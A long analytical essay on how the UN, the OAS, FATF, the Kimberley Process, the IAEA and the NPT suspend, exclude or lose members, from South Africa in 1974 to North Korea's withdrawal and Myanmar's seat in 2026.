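The OAS needs only a two-thirds vote to suspend a member, but the United Nations also needs the Security Council's recommendation. In more than eighty years, the UN has never suspended or expelled a member under its Charter. Governments have instead imposed smaller penalties by refusing a delegation's credentials, taking away the votes of members in debt, and suspending members from the UN Human Rights Council.

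### Why no one has used Articles 5 and 6

Article 5 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, suspend a state's rights and privileges. The Security Council must first have taken "preventive or enforcement action" against the state, such as sanctions, and must recommend the suspension. Only the Council can restore the rights. Article 6 lets the Assembly expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, again on the Council's recommendation.

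A recommendation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The veto applies because membership is a substantive matter, not a procedural one (McWhinney, 1976, *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N*). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes, but not from votes on membership. Russia could therefore veto its own suspension, and any permanent member can protect an ally. Governments rarely try to suspend or expel a member. The United Nations' *Articles 5 and 6*, part of the organization's digest of its own practice, records no questions about either article in the 2000s.

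### How the Assembly excluded South Africa

The most serious attempt was against South Africa, whose white minority government denied most of the population the vote. On 30 September 1974 the Assembly rejected the South African delegation's credentials, as it had every year since 1970. It also asked the Security Council to review the country's relationship with the UN. African governments wanted expulsion, and on 30 October the Council voted on it. Ten members voted in favor and two abstained. That would have been enough to pass, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed the proposal. The vote later became so obscure that a standard handbook stated that the Council had never discussed expelling anyone. *Adding to the record a failed 1974 proposal to expel South Africa* corrected the error.

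Suspension would have been a milder request. The United Nations digest lists speakers from eight countries who mentioned Article 5 during the Council's debate. But the same three governments could have vetoed suspension too, and it wasn't clear that the Council had yet taken the enforcement action that Article 5 requires. The Council did not impose a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa until 1977.

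The dispute then went back to the Assembly, where one delegate called the triple veto an "unprecedented collective misuse" of the permanent members' responsibility (United Nations, *A/PV.2281*). On 12 November the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that rejecting South Africa's credentials year after year was in effect a refusal to let its delegation take part in the Assembly's work. Earlier presidents had treated the rejections as a strong condemnation that still allowed the delegation to keep its seat. The United States challenged the ruling, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

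The UN's legal counsel had objected to this method in 1970. He considered cases where a head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed a delegation's papers and no rival claims the seat. He advised that rejecting the papers to keep such a member out amounts to suspending it in a way the Charter does not provide for. Supporters of the ruling answered that a government chosen by a small minority could not speak for South Africa. That was a fair complaint about the government, but the Assembly accepted papers from many dictatorships.

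The legal objection therefore seems right, but it had no practical effect because no court reviewed the ruling. The majority that upheld the ruling was also larger than the two-thirds the Assembly would have needed to suspend South Africa under Article 5, so a suspension lacked only the Security Council's recommendation.

South Africa remained a member, and its representatives could still address the Security Council, but the Assembly turned its delegation away again in 1979 and 1981. After the first election open to all South Africans, the Assembly accepted the new government's credentials on 23 June 1994, a step that did not require the Security Council's approval. It later excused the country from paying its dues for the years of exclusion. Apartheid lasted almost twenty years after Bouteflika's ruling and ended under pressure from strikes, protests, foreign sanctions and a debt crisis,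 so exclusion from the Assembly can have been only a small part of the cause.

Other states tried to get the General Assembly to reject Israel's credentials in 1982, after a similar vote at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, warned that if the Assembly excluded Israel, the United States would stop taking part in it and withhold its payments. The Assembly voted not to consider the challenge. A powerful enough ally can apparently protect a member from a credentials challenge, even though no state has a veto in the Assembly.

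### Yugoslavia, Myanmar and Afghanistan

In 1992 the UN had to consider whether Yugoslavia, which had broken up, still existed as a member. Serbia and Montenegro claimed its seat as the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The Security Council, with Russia voting in favor, recommended that the new state apply for membership and stay out of the Assembly meanwhile. The Assembly agreed by 127 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions. The UN's legal counsel explained that the decision neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. The old nameplate stayed in the Assembly hall, but nobody was allowed to sit behind it. In 2000, after President Slobodan Milošević fell from power, the new government applied for membership, and the country was soon admitted.

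The Assembly has been more cautious when two governments claim the same seat. In 2021 the army in Myanmar and the Taliban in Afghanistan overthrew governments whose ambassadors stayed on in New York. The nine-member Credentials Committee, which includes China, Russia and the United States, deferred its decision on both countries, and the Assembly approved the deferral without a vote (UN News, *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*). A deferral leaves the existing ambassador in place. The committee also deferred its decision on Afghanistan during the Taliban's first period in power, from 1996 to 2001 (Euronews, 2021).

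On 2 December 2026 the Assembly again deferred Myanmar's case, according to the Burmese news outlet DVB (2026), and the ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, began a sixth year on these terms. In a statement published in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 groups called the outcome a "public rejection" of Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup and is now president. In September his foreign ministry had called the ambassador's status "merely a temporary arrangement", according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*.

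China and Russia supply Myanmar's army with weapons but have not forced a vote on who holds Myanmar's seat. A campaigner told DVB that the two countries expect the army would lose badly, which would give its opponents a formal victory. By deferring the decision, the UN has avoided the problem the OAS had with Venezuela, where a majority seated one side's envoy and could not easily reverse that choice. But the envoys who stay are in a weak position. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* reported that Afghanistan has now gone six years without a speech in the Assembly's annual debate.

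### When a member in debt loses its vote

Article 19 is a demotion rule that takes effect without a vote. A member "shall have no vote" in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the preceding two full years. The Assembly may make an exception if the member could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Both sums include peacekeeping as well as the regular budget, and dues for the current year do not count as arrears until the following January.

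Suppose a state owes nothing at the start of 2024 and then stops paying. Its dues are $9 million for 2023, $10 million for 2024, and $12 million for each of the next two years.

| On 1 January | Arrears | Dues for the preceding two years | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $19 million | Yes |
| 2026 | $22 million | $22 million | No |
| 2027 | $34 million | $24 million | No, until it pays more than $10 million |

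The state can vote again once it brings its debt below the threshold, even if it still owes money. It can stay almost two years behind forever if it pays roughly one year's dues each year. The sums are tiny for the poorest countries, which are each charged 0.001 percent of the regular budget, according to Onmanorama (2026), or about $34,500 of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026.

The rule seems to work fairly well on small and middle-sized debtors. In February 2025 nine states had arrears above the threshold, according to Новости Mail's *Balkan Web*. By July 2026 only Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela remained on the list kept by ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva, and São Tomé had an exemption. Venezuela owed the equivalent of nearly 16 years' dues, probably partly because its assessment fell with its economy while its old debts did not. Iran lost its vote in 2021,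 as Arab News reported, and regained it by getting American permission to pay with money frozen in South Korea.

The penalty applies only in the Assembly. Gabon lost its vote there in 2023 but kept its vote on the Security Council, where it was serving a two-year term, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues*.

### The Assembly that avoided voting

The first serious test of Article 19 came when the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Congo and the Middle East. It argued that only the Security Council could authorize such operations and decide who paid for them. France also refused to pay for the Congo force. In 1962 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that the costs were expenses of the organization, which the Charter requires all members to share.

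By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union owed more than two years' dues, and France was about to. The United States insisted that members this far behind lost their vote automatically. The Soviet government replied that taking away a member's rights required a two-thirds vote, and hinted that it might leave the UN if the Assembly took away its vote.

The other members avoided the question by not holding votes. They approved only business to which no one objected, and chose new members of the Security Council by telling the Assembly's president in private whom they preferred. In February 1965 Albania demanded a return to normal voting. The Assembly held one vote, which confirmed that it would continue without voting. The United States let the Soviet delegation take part on the ground that the vote was only procedural.

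In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, accepted that the Assembly was unwilling to apply Article 19. He added that if other members could make exceptions to the duty to pay, the United States reserved the right to do the same. Members agreed not to invoke the article over unpaid dues for the two peacekeeping forces and to ask for voluntary contributions. Normal voting resumed that autumn.

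### How close the United States is to losing its vote

The United States is now the largest debtor. It paid none of its dues in 2025, a UN spokesman confirmed in China Daily, though it did pay some peacekeeping bills. Eugene Chen, in casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), put its total debt at $3.88 billion at the end of September 2025, not quite enough for it to lose its vote in 2026. He forecast that the debt could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026 and that the United States would have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027, which he thought very unlikely.

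The United States paid $827 million in September 2026: $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman said this removed the danger of the country losing its vote in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. The United States still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget, in addition to its peacekeeping debts. Its 22 percent share of the regular budget was about $759 million for 2026, so it owed about 21 months of regular dues. If it pays little in 2027, it will face the same threshold in January 2028.

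Article 19 probably had some influence on the payment, as it did in 1999, when the United States also paid enough to keep its vote. But the American government was also using the money as leverage. In April 2026 it had told the UN that it would not release what it owed without cost cuts and changes to limit China's influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). The United States would also keep its Security Council veto if it lost its Assembly vote, as Chen points out.

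### Suspensions from the Human Rights Council

The Assembly elects the 47 members of the Human Rights Council for three-year terms. The 2006 resolution that created the Council lets the Assembly suspend a member that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority of the Assembly members present and voting, and no country has a veto.

The Assembly first used this power on 1 March 2011, when it suspended Libya without a vote after Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters. Even Libya's diplomats in New York had turned against him. In November, a month after rebels killed Gaddafi, the Assembly restored Libya's seat by 123 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions.

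Russia had more support, but the Assembly still suspended it from the Human Rights Council on 7 April 2022, after evidence emerged that Russian soldiers had killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The vote was 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the majority was 79 percent. Under the OAS rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, the motion would have needed 129 votes and failed. Russia announced the same day that it was giving up its seat, much as it had tried to leave the Council of Europe before its expulsion. When it ran for a new term in October 2023, it received 83 votes and lost to Bulgaria and Albania.

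### Automatic and voted penalties

A member of the Human Rights Council keeps its seat unless other governments vote to suspend it. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member with two years' arrears automatically loses its vote in the General Assembly unless it can find a majority to excuse it. An automatic penalty is useful in a club whose members dislike taking sides, as when 58 of them abstained on suspending Russia from the Council.

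An automatic rule needs a trigger that outsiders can check. An accountant can work out whether a state owes two years' dues, but governments have to judge whether violations are gross and systematic. A state can still dispute a debt, as the Soviet Union did when it denied owing the money.

Someone also has to refuse to count the member's vote. In 1964 the Assembly had a clear text and a court's advice on its side, but most members cared more about keeping the Soviet Union in the UN than about collecting its debt. In 1974 Bouteflika had neither, but 91 governments supported him. In both years, other governments' support mattered more than the wording of the rules. No Assembly president has yet had to decide whether to reject an American vote.

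## Suspension in technical bodies

Some technical organizations can withhold benefits that matter more in practice than a vote at the United Nations, such as a legal market for diamonds or help with nuclear equipment. They also have written standards, and experts can check whether members meet them, which should make violations easier to agree on. The Financial Action Task Force, the Kimberley Process and the International Atomic Energy Agency have all penalized members, but in several cases the complaint had little to do with the technical standards.

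### Russia's suspension from the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and evaluates how well countries apply them. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty, and it decides by consensus.

FATF demoted Russia before suspending it. In June 2022 it barred Russia from leadership posts and from decisions on standards, evaluations and membership. It restricted Russia's role again in October, according to India Today NE's *Myanmar placed in ‘blacklist’, Russia sidelined by money-laundering watchdog FATF*. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, it suspended Russia's membership. Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia’s task force membership* (2023) says FATF had never suspended a member before. The earlier demotion probably made the suspension easier, because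 a member that still took part in membership decisions could have objected to its own suspension.

FATF said that Russia's actions ran counter to its core principles and grossly violated the members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect (Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*). FATF was judging the war and did not find that Russia's controls on money laundering had failed. Its last evaluation of those controls, in 2019, had been broadly favorable.

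Russia lost its seat in the FATF meetings where members write the standards and review one another. It must still apply the standards and pay its dues, as Orrick notes. It also stayed in the Eurasian Group, a regional body linked to FATF, and was chairing that group in June 2024, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024).

The Russian financial regulator says the suspension places no restrictions on banks in Russia or abroad, according to the state outlet Vesti.ru's *FATF*. The regulator has an obvious reason to play down the penalty, but it seems to be right on this point, because suspension from FATF does not require banks to do anything.

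### Why Russia is not on the blacklist

FATF's strongest penalty is to put a country on a public list, whether or not the country is a member. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) describes the two lists, which consist mostly of non-members. Countries on the "grey list" have serious deficiencies but have agreed to fix them by set dates. For countries on the "blacklist", FATF asks governments to make their banks apply stricter checks and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. The blacklist currently consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

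A country leaves the grey list once inspectors have confirmed on a visit that it has completed its action plan (The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*). FATF moved Myanmar to the blacklist in October 2022 because it had not carried out much of its plan more than a year after the deadline. At the same meeting, FATF restricted Russia for a second time.

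Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia. In 2023, its government argued that Russia was trading arms and fuel with North Korea and linking its banking system with Iran's (Ukrinform, *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*). FATF (2024) also expressed concern about Russia's growing financial ties with countries under countermeasures. In October 2024, the members discussed a Ukrainian proposal but did not adopt it (O'Donoghue, *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*). When a journalist raised the question in February 2025, FATF's president, Elisa de Anda, answered that suspension was a different process from any listing (AML Intelligence, 2025).

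One obstacle is the consensus rule. *EU will add Russia to blacklist of countries with high risk*, citing Politico, attributes the failure to blacklist Russia to resistance from the BRICS countries. Brazil, China, India and South Africa, all FATF members, had allowed the suspension, perhaps because it cost their own banks nothing, whereas a blacklisting would have made it riskier for those banks to do business with Russia.

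The criteria are another obstacle. Russia had not failed an evaluation or missed the deadlines of an action plan. TASS, the Russian state news agency, claimed in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* that FATF had found no objective reasons to list the country. FATF has not said this publicly, but listing Russia for the invasion would have made it easier for every other listed country to call the lists political.

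The pressure has since eased. OBOZ.UA's *Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF* reports that after the June 2026 meeting FATF issued no separate statement on Russia and only noted in one line that the suspension stood. The article blames Ukraine's own financial intelligence agency for doing too little. The latest meeting ran from 28 to 30 October 2026 (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). It left Russia suspended and on neither list.

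The European Commission put Russia on the EU's own list of high-risk countries in 2025, which means stricter checks by European banks. Members that cannot get a consensus can still act together this way, but only in the markets they control.

### What a listing can do

Research on FATF's lists suggests that they affect both investment and legislation. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. This is a large effect, and some of it may be due to other problems the controls did not fully account for. Listed countries often have corruption or political instability, which also deter investors.

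In a 2019 article, the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by FATF were more likely to have made terrorist financing a crime in the way its standards require. She argues that banks and investors do much of the enforcement because they treat a listing as a sign of risk. This goes beyond what FATF asks of them for grey-listed countries. National Law Review points out that grey-listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer connected to a country.

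Neither study measures the effect of suspension, which FATF has used only once. Listing does not always work, since Iran and North Korea have spent years on the blacklist without meeting FATF's demands.

### How the Kimberley Process closes a market

In the Kimberley Process, suspension itself does the economic damage. The scheme began in 2003 to keep the legal trade free of "conflict diamonds", which rebels sell to finance wars against legitimate governments. Participating countries may trade rough diamonds only with one another, and the exporting government must certify each shipment. A country that loses its place cannot legally ship diamonds to any participant, according to JCK's *Congo Booted From Kimberley Process*.

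An early case was the Republic of Congo, which the Kimberley Process removed in July 2004. A review team had visited that year with the government's consent (Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* (2004)). It found that the country was exporting about 100 times as many diamonds as it was estimated to produce, according to an article kept by Global Policy Forum. Officials also declared gem-quality stones at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the market price was $75.90. The government denied the allegations and called the removal arbitrary, but could not explain where the diamonds came from.

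Accounts differ on what to call Congo's penalty and on whether other countries had received it first. JCK described Congo as the first country to be suspended, while IDEX Online counted it as the third, after the Central African Republic and Lebanon. A British minister called it an expulsion in Hansard (2004) and said Britain would consider any request for technical help. Expulsion may be the better word, because Congo had to be readmitted.

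While the Republic of Congo was outside the Kimberley Process, it could still legally sell diamonds to Lebanon, because Lebanon was not a participant either. Lebanese customs recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from Congo (Global Witness, 2005). But Lebanon wanted to join, and each new participant left Congo with fewer places to sell. Congo rebuilt its domestic controls (Deibert, 2007) and regained its place in November 2007 (Kimberley Process, 2007). The scheme worked fairly well here because the government profited from the legal trade and was also able to fix the problem.

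### Smuggling from the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic is a harder case, because the scheme was meant to cut off armed groups, but others lost the legal market instead. Beevor (2024) recounts the history in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, an interview-based study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

Participants suspended the country for two months in 2003, after the rebel leader François Bozizé seized power. His forces had exploited diamonds, but once he became president he no longer counted as a rebel, so his diamonds no longer met the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. Another rebel coalition, Séléka, took the capital in March 2013, and participants suspended the country again that May.

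The Kimberley Process eased its suspension of the Central African Republic from 2015 onward for districts in the southwest. According to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, a district had to be under government control, free of rebel interference and safe to move around in, and officials had to be able to trace its diamonds. Eight districts had qualified by 2019. The remaining restrictions lasted until November 2024.

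Legal exports fell from 365,917 carats in 2012 to 10,653 in 2016 and had recovered only to 118,044 by 2022. Smuggling seems to have replaced much of this trade. One civil society expert told Beevor that smugglers took about 10 to 20 percent of the country's diamonds before 2013. A former member of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on the country told her that most illicit sellers now sell only 10 to 20 percent officially and smuggle the rest out. Estimates of the value of diamonds smuggled out between 2016 and 2020 range from $183 million to $240 million.

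Many of these stones went through Cameroon, where some received false certificates, according to a Partnership Africa Canada report described in National Jeweler's *Conflict Diamonds Are Crossing Into Cameroon, Report Says* (2016). A smuggled stone with a certificate from a participant in good standing could enter the legal market.

The war would have damaged the legal trade even without the suspension. Militias drove out many of the Muslim traders who had financed miners and bought their stones, and the UN sanctioned one of the largest buying houses in 2015. But the suspension hurt legal traders further by closing their market while smugglers could still sell. Miners received lower prices, and many turned to gold, which carried no similar restrictions. Armed groups could also profit from gold, and a former UN expert told Beevor that conflict financing had probably shifted from diamonds to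 gold without falling overall.

The scheme could do little else to help. The Belgian research institute IPIS points out that the scheme has no budget of its own to help countries meet its standards. IPIS concludes in *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* that the embargo often harmed small-scale miners more than armed groups.

A penalty on a single company seems to have worked better. The UN sanctioned the buying house Badica after Belgian authorities seized diamonds in Antwerp that investigators traced to rebel areas. Badica agreed to stricter checks on its suppliers, and the UN lifted the sanctions in 2021. However, the penalty required strong evidence against a particular firm, and experts believed other firms were also dealing in diamonds from rebel areas.

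According to IPIS, politics mattered more than the criteria when participants ended the Central African Republic's suspension. Russia had put the question on the agenda while chairing the scheme in 2020 and 2021. The United Arab Emirates, whose diamond hub in Dubai already handled most of the country's legal exports, made the next push as chair in 2024. A review team visited that September, and in November the participants reopened every district, including areas where rebels were still active. They asked only for progress reports. IPIS belongs to the civil society coalition that criticized the decision, but others shared its concern about the rebels. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* cited a warning from the International Crisis Group that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas.

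### How the IAEA excluded Israel for an afternoon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its founding treaty, published by the IAEA, provides for two penalties for breaking the rules:

- **Loss of assistance.** Under Article XII.C, the Board of Governors can cut off technical help and ask for materials and equipment back if a state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time. A simple majority of the Board's members voting is enough. The Board must also report the breach to the UN Security Council, as it later did with Iran.
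- **Suspension.** Under Article XIX.B, the General Conference, where every member has one vote, can suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the treaty or an agreement made under it. This requires a recommendation from the Board and two-thirds of the members present and voting.

The treaty has no clause on expulsion. Article XIX.A takes away the vote of members with two years' arrears, much like the UN rule.

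In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi research reactor that was under IAEA inspection. That September the agency's General Conference voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to cut off technical assistance to Israel, IAEA records show. The measure also threatened Israel with suspension the following year if it had not complied with a Security Council resolution calling on it to accept inspections of its own nuclear sites.

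On the morning of 24 September 1982, the Conference voted 43 to 27, with 16 abstentions, in favour of suspending Israel, four votes short of the two-thirds needed. IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) sets out the arguments. The American delegate said that a single attack could not be a persistent violation and that the Board had never recommended suspension. Iraq answered the argument that UN bodies should include every state by saying that the treaty provided for suspension and did not mention such a principle. Belgium called the bombing an act of piracy but voted against suspension because it wanted to keep persuading Israel to accept inspections.

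That afternoon Iraq proposed rejecting the Israeli delegation's credentials instead, which needed only a simple majority. The vote tied at 40 to 40, and the president announced that the proposal had failed. The delegate of Madagascar then said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The agency's legal director advised counting the late vote, the president agreed, and the Conference rejected an American appeal by 40 votes to 37. The proposal passed by 41 to 40, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983). Israel had voted in its own case, and the proposal would have passed the first time without its vote.

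The afternoon vote drew much more opposition than the morning vote and slightly less support, but it passed because its threshold was lower. A majority had got around the suspension clause, as at the United Nations in 1974. A club that sets a high threshold for suspension should probably make it equally hard to reject credentials for political reasons.

The session ended the same day, so Israel missed only a few hours of meetings. Britain, the United States and Italy walked out, and the American government then reduced its presence in the agency and stopped its payments, according to a United Nations record from later that year. According to an American government document from December 1981, suspending Israel would force the United States to leave the Conference and reconsider its role in the agency (National Security Archive, 1981). The United States returned in February 1983, after the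 agency's director general confirmed that Israel was still a full member. When other states challenged Israel's credentials again that autumn, the United States repeated its threat (IAEA), and Israel kept its seat.

### Whether measurable standards make a club faster

Technical bodies have not been consistently faster than political ones. The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic about two months after Séléka took power, but FATF took a year to suspend Russia, while the Council of Europe, a political body, did so in a day. Technical bodies can be slow even when a breach is obvious. FATF waited more than a year after Myanmar missed its deadline before blacklisting it.

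Measurable standards seem to narrow disputes over a state's suspension or removal. Congo's government could call its removal arbitrary, but it still had to account for the missing production figures. Measurable standards also give a state a clearer way to regain its standing. The four countries that left FATF's grey list in October 2026 had each completed an agreed plan, whereas nobody has published the steps that would end Russia's suspension.

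They help much less when the complaint is about a war. The World Bank's founding treaty restricts political considerations, so *Suspending Belarus and Russia from the World Bank and EBRD*, by the lawyers Francesco Seatzu and Paolo Vargiu in Völkerrechtsblog, would base a suspension on the economic damage caused by the invasion of Ukraine. The Bank chose a quicker response that left both countries' membership unchanged. On 2 March 2022, six days after the invasion began, it announced that it had stopped its programs in Russia and Belarus.

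### Inspections after a penalty

When a penalty weakens a technical body's ties with a state, the body can lose information as well as influence. The Kimberley Process can count certified diamonds, but it has only rough estimates of how many are smuggled. FATF limited this loss by leaving Russia in its regional group and keeping its duties in force.

The risk is greater for a body that inspects weapons-related sites. In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon before IAEA inspectors could take the measurements needed to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended technical assistance to North Korea, except for medical projects. Three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency. The IAEA's treaty lets a member withdraw by written notice and sets no notice period.

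The loss of assistance may have been more of a pretext than a cause, since North Korea was already facing the threat of UN sanctions. The assistance was also small compared with what North Korea could gain from its nuclear program, so the Board's penalty had little chance of changing its behavior.

North Korea claimed that it no longer had to admit inspectors. The agency disagreed, because that duty came from a separate safeguards agreement linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea had not yet left. Leaving the agency therefore did not automatically end the right to inspect. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and after North Korea reached a deal with the United States that October, they monitored a freeze on the reactor. The deal probably did more than the legal argument to keep them there.

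## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, it was still a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. No other state has given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, though Iranian lawmakers now want their country to do so. More than twenty years after North Korea's announcement, the other members have still not settled whether it is still legally a party.

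### The treaty's bargain and its exit clause

The NPT took effect in 1970. Only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons under it, and they must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections and accounting rules. In return, it keeps the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from members able to give it.

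Civilian and military nuclear programs use much of the same equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and spent reactor fuel contains plutonium. A member can acquire the equipment and material legally, with foreign help and under inspection, then withdraw from the treaty once it has what it needs for a weapon.

Article X makes leaving fairly easy. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to all other members and the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events. The member judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, and no body can refuse the exit or lengthen the notice period. The notice gives the Council a chance to respond, but Article X doesn't require it to.

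### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty gave North Korea eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took more than six years. The agency first sent the wrong kind of draft, and North Korea then refused to sign while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. President George H. W. Bush announced the weapons' removal in 1991, and the safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. By then North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years.

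North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because one form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the separation happened. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea therefore probably had more plutonium than it admitted, though the inspectors could not tell how much. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste from plutonium separation.

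In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal under Article X. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the agency's alleged bias. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, but they had no power to reject the notice.

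The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

### The Agreed Framework and the last day of notice

North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and its plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon, let inspectors monitor the freeze, and remain a party to the NPT. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons, with a target date of 2003. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the work on the new reactors was complete. In the meantime it claimed a special status between membership and withdrawal, and used this to limit what inspectors could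 do.

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

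On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993 and did not have to start again. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons and would use its nuclear program only for peaceful purposes such as generating electricity.

Article X does not mention suspending a notice, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state only to revoke one. If North Korea in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it needed to give three months' notice again, and the earliest date it could have left was 10 April 2003. If a state could suspend its notice one day before it took effect, it could stay in the treaty for years and then leave with a day's warning, so the notice period would not protect the other members. A club can avoid this argument by stating in its treaty that a member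 may revoke its notice but not suspend it, and that any later notice must run for the full period.

### Why nobody settled North Korea's status

Even by the longer count, North Korea's notice period ended in April 2003, which should have settled the dispute over the dates. But some governments also doubted that a state already in breach of the treaty could validly leave it, or that North Korea's stated reasons met the standard in Article X. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, an account of the treaty's 2026 review conference, reports that the other members do not recognize the withdrawal as legally valid.

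The treaty's members have never formally ruled on whether North Korea is still a member, partly because the NPT has no body with the authority to do so. Either ruling would also have been awkward. Accepting the exit would have meant conceding that a state can break the treaty, get caught and then leave. Insisting that North Korea was still a member would have given it a seat at the review conferences, which work by consensus, so it could have blocked any criticism of itself. When members met in the spring of 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself and left the question open. Later chairs did much the same.

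Official sources have not settled whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* puts the number of parties at 191. All but four of the UN's 193 members have joined at some point, as have the Holy See and Palestine, so the total is 191 only if it includes North Korea. The Security Council was no clearer in 2006, when it demanded both that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and that it "return" to the treaty.

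This probably matters less than it seems, because the Council also ordered North Korea in 2006 to give up its nuclear weapons and to act in accordance with the obligations of NPT members. That order binds North Korea under the UN Charter whether or not it is still a party to the NPT. But the order came almost four years after the notice, and North Korea has ignored it.

### How slowly the Security Council reacted to the exit

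The Council responded much faster to weapons tests than to either notice of withdrawal:

| Event | Council's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal, 12 March 1993 | Resolution 825 called on North Korea to reconsider, without a penalty | About two months |
| Second notice, 10 January 2003 | A meeting on 9 April, with no resolution or formal statement | About three months |
| Missile tests, 5 July 2006 | Resolution 1695 told states to stop missile-related trade | Ten days |
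| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718 imposed binding sanctions | Five days |

In February 2003, the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council while the three-month period was still running on the longer count. China, which has a veto and did not want its neighbor to collapse, opposed Council action and preferred talks. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq. The Council finally met on the last day before the exit would take effect on that count, and took no action. Three months was too short for the Council to respond even to a weapons program that depended on large, slow industrial plants, and it could be far too short for AI.

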